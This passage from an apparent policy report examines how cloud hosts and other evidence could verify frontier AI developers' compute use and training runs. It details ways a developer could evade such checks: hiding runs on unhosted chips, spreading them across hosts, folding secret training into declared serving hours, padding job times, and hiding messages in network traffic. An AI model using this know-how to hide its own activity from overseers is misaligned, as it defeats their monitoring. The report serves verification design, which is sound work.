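| Only leases with a published size and an expected opening by then | 49% | 49% |
| Half of all capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic add after 2026 | 41% | 37% |
| All capacity that they add after 2026 | 27% | 19% |

The first row includes the five Fluidstack sites and OpenAI's Milam County site in 2027, then adds Anthropic's Kentucky lease and the first part of OpenAI's Ohio campus in 2028, on the assumption that all of them open on time. It leaves out Theseus, which has published no sizes, and Georgia, where the size of the first phase is unknown. All five Fluidstack sites are counted as unhosted, although Fluidstack may run the network there. In the second and third rows, everything in use at the end of 2026 is counted as hosted.

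The last row is close to a worst case, because Anthropic has large minimum commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Oracle is still building sites for OpenAI. But the first row is probably too optimistic, because direct leases could replace hosted compute as well as add to it. Cape Fear Advisors quotes Anthropic's plan to use Anthropic Direct to "backfill" its expensive short-term compute (about half of its compute spending in the third quarter of 2026) with cheaper long-term capacity. For 2027 and 2028, coverage of about 40–45% seems more likely than either extreme.

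Rentals between developers affect coverage less. If SpaceX took back the chips Anthropic rents at Colossus to use for its own models, coverage at the end of 2027 would fall by one or two percentage points. The rental contracts Meta has already signed could raise it by about as much.

The sites already under construction show little sign of a decline in cloud providers' share. The five largest planned sites on Epoch AI's list should have 9.1 GW of IT power by the end of 2028. Oracle and Amazon would host 40% of that, or 65% if all of Microsoft's capacity is included. But Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started, so the list leaves out OpenAI's Ohio campus. Adding the full 8 GW planned there for 2032 would cut those shares to 21% and 35%, so most of the decline could come after 2028.

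### Why covering half the compute doesn't catch half the training runs

Developers choose where their training runs go, and one that wanted to break a promise would choose the machines nobody else could see. So even with 48% of the compute covered, hosts could not count on having some view of about half the runs, as they could if developers placed each run on a random set of chips.

Serving customers makes this easier. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving users and R&D, including training. Suppose a developer has one million H100e, 80% of it with cloud providers, and uses half of its compute to serve customers. It could do all of the serving on the hosted chips and keep the other 200,000 H100e for training. At the 40% utilization assumed for New Carlisle, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a week. The scheme would not cover that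 training run, even though it would cover 80% of the developer's compute.

Training runs also use only part of a large fleet. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with one million H100e could do dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once. Most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A developer could therefore move one run to a site without a host and leave the hosts' totals almost unchanged.

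The size of the largest block of uncovered chips often matters more than the percentage covered. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that if trends continued, the largest training run in 2027 could use the equivalent of around 2.5 million H100s. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing capacity to power, that would require about 2.1 GW. Anthropic's five Fluidstack sites would provide 1.4 GW, enough for about two-thirds of such a run. If half of new capacity were under direct leases and OpenAI and Anthropic shared that half equally, each would have about 2.7 GW without a host by the end of 2027, enough for the whole run.

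When a run doesn't fit on the developer's unhosted sites, the developer needs a host, which then has a chance to notice the run. But the host may see only part of it. With links as fast as those Microsoft built between its Fairwater sites, a developer could split a run between hosted and unhosted sites, and a host with a third of a very large run could mistake it for an ordinary medium-sized one.

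### Adding up records from several hosts

Even the half the scheme would cover is split among many companies. OpenAI has signed with Google and Amazon in addition to its three main suppliers, and each provider can see only its own machines.

Suppose OpenAI performed 4 × 10²⁵ operations with each of four hosts, and the limit for a quarter was 10²⁶. Its total would be 60% over the limit, but under Egan and Heim's rules no host would have issued the first warning, which comes at half the limit. To detect the excess, someone would have to collect the four hosts' reports and add them.

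The verifier first needs a common unit, because Amazon would report Trainium chips, Google TPUs and Oracle mostly Nvidia GPUs. By peak 8-bit speed, one million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs count as 2.3 million H100e, so adding up chip counts would be misleading. This is another reason for hosts to report chip-hours by type. Even the converted total is only a rough guide, because a developer may get closer to peak speed on one kind of chip than on another.

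Providers' peak figures also have to be from the same time to be added together. If Amazon and Google each reported that Anthropic's use peaked at 500,000 H100e during the quarter, Anthropic might still never have used a million at once, because it could have moved the same work from one to the other. Chip-hours can be added even if the dates differ, since moving a job doesn't change how many it uses. Hourly records from both providers would show how much was running at once.

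If the reports are accurate and count each chip once, their sum is the minimum the developer used. It can prove that the developer exceeded a limit on its total usage, but not that it stayed under the limit. A developer's records can be scattered even if it is hiding nothing. Anthropic, for example, already spreads its work over several suppliers, partly to save money, as Forlini reported.

### What the figures leave out

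The estimates cover only the five US developers with the most compute. They omit the frontier labs inside Microsoft and Amazon, whose size Epoch AI does not know. Both companies run these labs on their own chips, so including them would lower the ceiling on the share of frontier compute a cloud-based scheme could cover.

These figures also cover all the compute available to each developer, including idle chips, and they are a year old. Since then, Anthropic has rented all of Colossus 1. Moving that cluster's 276,000 H100e from SpaceXAI's total to Anthropic's would have raised the 2025 ceiling from 48% to 52%. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, so Anthropic's choice between clouds and direct leases will matter more each year.

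The most important omission is China. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about one million H100e. If frontier developers used all of that compute and the scheme could cover none of it, the ceiling would fall from 48% to about 41%. The largest known Chinese sites are small by US standards. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

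Some Chinese developers do use outside hosts. Alibaba and other Chinese cloud companies rent out chips, but they would probably report to a foreign verifier only under an international agreement. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad. Epoch AI's 5% figure excludes both these rentals and smuggled chips. A cloud-based scheme might cover the rentals abroad more easily than it could cover any data center in China, because the host may operate in a country that has joined the scheme.

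## What could attest to compute that no cloud provider sees

At the end of 2025, outside hosts could have attested to at most about half of frontier compute, and to very little of what Google, Meta and SpaceXAI ran for themselves. A verifier needs other evidence to check the rest, as well as the sites that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to lease directly. Governments and researchers have tried or proposed six kinds of evidence.

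| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports | Who must cooperate | Where it helps most | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legally required reports from whoever has a large cluster | Capacity, on the developer's word | The government and the developer | Direct leases and owned clusters | Needs a new law or rule |
| Chip makers' and lessors' records | Capacity | The seller or the lessor | Direct leases, and owned clusters with purchased chips | Records exist, but tracking the chips afterward is harder |
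| Satellite images and permits | Rough capacity | Nobody | Large sites, whoever owns them | In use |
| Compute accounting | Usage and workload | The developer, and a trusted place to rerun jobs | Any site where a verifier can install sensors | Sensors exist, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
| Records signed by the chips | Workload | The chip maker and the developer | Owned clusters | Some features exist, but secure versions are years away |
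| Network monitoring | Workload, when combined with reruns | The developer and whoever controls the building | Direct leases and owned clusters | Published designs |

### Reports from whoever has the chips

The simplest remedy is a law that makes everyone with a large cluster report it, as Executive Order 14110 did in 2023. The order required any company that acquired, developed or possessed a cluster above a set threshold to tell the government the cluster's location and computing power, so owning the machines didn't exempt a developer. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 50,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. Each of the five largest sites of November 2026 has at least 15 times that capacity.

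In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. They would have covered large clusters and training runs, including those companies planned for the next six months. The order was revoked in January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule, and the proposal seems to have gone no further.

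In these reports, developers would have stated their own capacity, so the reports would not have been attestations, but they would still have helped a verifier. An inspector could have compared the declared clusters with sales records and satellite images, and an employee who knew of an unlisted cluster could have pointed to a specific false statement.

A similar law today would have to deal with sites that several companies share. At Anthropic's Fluidstack sites, the building owner, the chip owner, Fluidstack and Anthropic could each argue that another of them "possesses" the cluster. Requiring both the chip owner and the operator to report the cluster would close that gap, and including serial numbers would prevent chips from being counted twice.

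### The November 2026 rule on Chinese customers

US law restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The bureau's newest rule addresses this problem. The bureau had held since 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

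The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect when it was published on November 19, 2026. An exporter needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that supplies a significant volume of compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. If a data center takes on such customers later, its owner or operator may need the license. The requirement applies even to a holder of the chips who had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

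"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The 2023 order's threshold was more than 60 times as high. The new rule also counts data centers that share work over a network as a single system. A similar provision in a reporting law would stop a developer from staying under the threshold by spreading a cluster over several linked sites.

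The rule doesn't seem to require much record-keeping about how customers use the chips. Data centers must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. An operator also has to know how much capacity it supplies to Chinese-owned companies. The threshold is based on what those customers could compute at full speed, so checking it requires only capacity records. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule lists no duty to log chip-hours or jobs.

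One exemption from the license requirement does depend on the workload. It covers commercial recommender systems, such as those that online stores and social networks use. An operator that relies on it needs some way to know that its customer is running such a system. As at Meta, power and network readings probably won't be enough to confirm this.

The rule shows that the government can impose a duty on whoever holds the chips, whatever that company calls itself. It provides no evidence about what OpenAI or SpaceXAI does domestically. A domestic version would need a different legal basis, since export controls concern shipments and transfers abroad.

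### Following the chips from the factory

Chip makers and leasing companies already keep records that could support a capacity claim, such as Nvidia's record of its sales to SpaceXAI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers. Few companies make advanced chips, so their output is easier to monitor. Developers may also learn to spread a training run over many small sites, which would be hard to find.

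A delivery record only shows where the chips were on the day of delivery, so someone has to confirm later that they are still there. Inspectors could count them and install cameras to check that none leave. This needs no new technology, but the developer has to let the inspectors in.

Chips could also prove their rough location remotely. Servers in known places would send a message to a chip, which would sign a reply with a secret key. A signal travels about 200 km per millisecond through optical fiber, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 200 km away. The method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it on a machine elsewhere, and *Mechanisms to Verify* expects that chips would need better protection. Even a perfectly secure version would only place a chip in a region, so it couldn't distinguish Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents in full, from Colossus 2 nearby,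 where SpaceXAI trains Grok.

The November rule will give the US government records of at least some of the chips that American developers and clouds place in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chips going to those countries now need a license, but US-based companies can receive them without one if the exporter reports the transaction.

A verifier with everyone's sales records could try to account for every chip sold. Each should appear on a host's list, in a developer's declaration or in a record of scrapped hardware, and any that didn't would need an explanation. Epoch AI's estimates put the world's total at roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. If 1% of that were missing from the records, the missing chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a week at 40% utilization. Spare parts, breakdowns and chips in transit could easily account for 1%, so the records would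 have to be unusually accurate to rule out a hidden cluster.

### Satellite images, permits and power

Outsiders can observe a data center without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute finds a site and estimates its size. The institute starts with news, company announcements and local permits, then looks for the building in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched the area for cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled Amazon's in Indiana. A modern AI data center usually has outdoor cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation, and few warehouses or factories have all three.

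The researchers then count the cooling units and measure their fans:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two large fans each, which led to an estimate of 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow in a permit works out to about 212 MW.

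Most estimates are less exact. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another once led to an estimate of 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size. Epoch AI therefore uses several sources when it can. For Stargate Abilene, six sources gave estimates of total facility power ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

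Converting power into computing capacity requires knowing the chip type, which satellites can't see. Unless a company has disclosed it, Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. Its capacity estimates depend partly on its estimates of chip purchases, so the two aren't fully independent checks on each other.

This method covers a large but uncertain share of global AI compute. In September, Epoch AI estimated the share at 44%, across 86 sites. By December 3, the estimate had risen to 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 MW are the easiest to miss, and together they could hold a lot of compute.

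Images are useful for exposing large exaggerations, such as Musk's January claim about Colossus 2, but they can't settle disputes over small differences. If the true IT power of Colossus 2 is within a factor of 1.4 of Epoch AI's November estimate, it lies between 890 and 1,740 MW. Anyone enforcing a limit on capacity could use such figures to decide where to send inspectors, but not to prove a 10% violation.

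Thermal images from drones can help show whether a site is running. They don't identify the workload, because chips give off heat whether they train a model or serve one. Epoch AI notes that it sometimes can't tell who uses a data center, or how much of it they use, because cloud contracts are often secret.

Electricity records also show when the site was busy, if the utility or the gas supplier will share them, but they are too coarse to reveal small jobs. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day, according to Ansari. That is an average of 150 kW, which would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation in a gigawatt site's power use.

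### Compute accounting

Compute accounting is the most promising way to infer what ran at a site from its capacity when no cloud provider hosts it. The developer declares every job and the chip-hours it used, and the total has to match the chip-hours the site could have supplied. If the verifier can confirm the declared jobs, too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden one.

Suppose a site has 1,000 chips and a verifier examines 100 hours, or 100,000 chip-hours. The developer has secretly trained a model and included the training time in the hours it reports for serving customers.

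| Activity | Declared chip-hours | True chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 50,000 | 41,000 |
| Experiments | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Safety tests | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Secret training | 0 | 9,000 |
| Idle or broken | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The verifier first checks the total chip-hours. Delivery records confirm the 1,000 chips, and power sensors confirm that they were idle for about 10,000 chip-hours. If the developer had left the training out of its log, 9,000 chip-hours would be missing. Here the log accounts for all the chip-hours, so the verifier has to test whether the entries are true.

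The verifier can check the log by picking records at random, repeating the work from the stored inputs and comparing the results. Suppose the log contains one record for each of the 90,000 busy chip-hours, and 9,000 of the customer-service records are invented. If every invented record fails this test, the formula for spot checks at Google gives a 95% chance of catching at least one with only 29 reruns (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95), or about 0.03% of the declared work. The number of reruns needed depends on the share of false records and hardly at all on the size of the site. At New Carlisle, a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations would take up about 2% of the chip-hours in 90 days, so the verifier would need about 150 reruns for the same chance.

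For long training runs, the developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals. The verifier would start from one copy, repeat the training steps that followed and check whether they produced the next copy.

The developer could also keep its records otherwise genuine but overstate how long each job took. In the example, it would add 22% to the time for every customer request. Reruns would still produce the right answers, so the verifier would have to judge whether each job needed that much time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this as an open research problem. Solving it requires working out how efficiently a given job can run on a given cluster and how much power it should draw. A related problem is detecting code and data designed to pass a partial rerun.

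Large models can also produce different results from the same inputs, because small rounding differences can build up. The verifier must either tolerate some mismatch or closely control the conditions of the rerun.

The reruns also need a site where the developer is willing to send its models and the verifier will trust the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes small clusters that both sides can physically secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order" between rival states. It should be easier to set up between US companies, which could all use the same auditor and courts.

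### Records signed by the chips

A log is harder to falsify if the chips produce and sign it. Secure boot can prevent a machine from starting unapproved software. Confidential computing, which some Nvidia GPUs already offer, shields data while the chip works on it and can prove what software is running. Together, these features could support records of which program ran, on which model, and for how many chip-hours.

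Confidential computing is normally sold to protect customers from the company that owns the machine. On an owned cluster, it would have to protect the verifier's log from the owner, who can open the machine and work on it for months. *Mechanisms to Verify* warned in 2024 that existing chips might not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. They might be secure enough if the owner is a company that mainly wants to reassure its competitors and faces heavy penalties if someone finds signs of tampering.

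Ansari compares three ways to measure computation on the chip itself. The cheapest uses counters that the H100 already has, which record operations, memory accesses and power. Nvidia built them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so they offer the least protection against a dishonest owner. The second design scatters up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each tracking how much computing the owner's license still allows. At fewer than 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would together take up about 0.5% of an H100. The third puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors all the data going to and from the AI chip. This is easier to secure but could slow the chip down, and no one has published by how much.

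Ansari judges that on-chip metering still needs research and cites an earlier assessment that found no working prototypes. He also cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature. If work had started in early 2026, enough chips would have it sometime between late 2031 and 2034. The five-year leases on Anthropic's first racks will end around the start of that period. A separate device that operators can add to existing chips could arrive sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

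### Monitoring what enters and leaves a site

Network monitoring doesn't require changing the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, of everything that passes. The auditor receives only the hashes and the times, and the developer keeps the data.

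The auditor can later pick any hash and ask for the data behind it. The developer sends the data to a secure facility, which checks that it matches the hash and reruns the declared job to see whether the output is the same. The auditor learns the result without seeing the data. According to Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a developer that had misreported 0.1% of its records.

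The design also protects each side from the other. The developer might hide messages in the timing of its traffic or in the technical fields of each data packet, so the device rewrites those fields with random numbers that neither side controls alone. The auditor might try to extract secrets through the device, so the developer gets an optical copy of everything the auditor receives. Cankaya and colleagues chose this design so that the two sides don't have to agree on a processor they both trust.

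The device is meant to make it very hard to get the results of a secret training run out of the building unnoticed, though it would not directly stop the run. It works only if someone also guards the building against other connections. The design builds on devices that researchers have tested separately, including a traffic-cleaning device made in 2020 from ordinary network switching hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. They had in mind a site that serves customers, but a site that exchanges training data with others would send very different traffic.

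A simpler approach is to limit the speed of the network. *Mechanisms to Verify* gives the example of groups of 128 chips that have fast links to each other and very slow ones to everything else. Such a group can answer customers' questions, since sending text requires little data, but it can't usefully take part in a large training run, which requires chips to exchange far more. The verifier would only have to inspect the network, not the developer's code.

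This would suit Colossus 1, where Anthropic has said it will serve subscribers. If the site's more than 220,000 GPUs were divided into about 1,700 such groups, Anthropic could prove that it wasn't using the site for one large training run. But it could no longer switch chips between training and serving within a day, as it reportedly does at Project Rainier.

### Combining the evidence at a leased site

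At the Fluidstack sites, an auditor could check the leasing vehicle's delivery records and the landlords' power limits against Epoch AI's estimate from satellite images. A badly misstated figure would have to match all three to go undetected. Power readings from each rack would also support a rough claim about usage. None of this needs new technology, although a contract or a law would have to give the auditor access to the records.

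To attest to the workload, Anthropic would have to supply its job log and accept reruns. The landlord controls the doors and cable entry routes, so it could confirm that nobody had moved racks out or added a connection that bypassed the network monitor. Some of these leases run for 20 years, and writing meters and inspection rights into new ones now would be far easier than renegotiating them after the developer has moved in.

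### Combining the evidence at an owned cluster

At Colossus 2, almost all evidence other than sales records, satellite images and gas deliveries would come from SpaceXAI. The verifier would therefore have to install its own power sensors and cameras and send inspectors regularly, which requires far more cooperation than asking a landlord for its files.

The verifier would still face a margin of error. Suppose it could account for 95% of the computing at Colossus 2. At 40% utilization, the unexplained 5% could perform about 4.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Rerunning jobs would help only with those in the log, so the verifier would need accurate sensors or signed records to reduce the unexplained share.

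Employees could provide evidence sooner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programs and staff interviews as relatively simple and ready to use, and says their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A large training run usually involves many engineers, so keeping one secret for months would be risky. A gradual shift of chips from one team to another could be easier to hide.

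Google would be harder to check than SpaceXAI, because DeepMind shares a fleet with Search and advertising. A job log for DeepMind alone wouldn't account for the full capacity of any building, so Google would also have to declare work unrelated to frontier AI. Google might accept checks more readily if it moved DeepMind's training to separate halls, though it would lose the flexibility it values.

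### What a host would still add

With good sensors, an accurate log and regular reruns, a verifier could learn more about workloads at an owned cluster than Amazon can learn about Anthropic's at New Carlisle. A cloud provider would still make the job much easier. Compute accounting starts from the total amount of compute, which a host can calculate from records of which machines were working and who had them. Without a host, the verifier has to estimate that total from deliveries and power draw, and any error in the estimate could hide undeclared work.

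A host also has people on site every day who don't work for the developer. They replace broken machines and would probably notice if a hall were much busier than its declared jobs implied, which an inspector who visits once a month could miss.

A cloud provider's records of past use are its hardest advantage to replace. Suppose a developer promises in January 2027 to use a third less compute than it did in 2026. In Anthropic's case, Amazon may still have records of 2026 chip-hours and power draw, made for billing and maintenance before anyone had promised a cut. At a site with no cloud provider, new sensors would measure use only from the day they were installed, and the verifier would have to take the developer's word for its earlier use.
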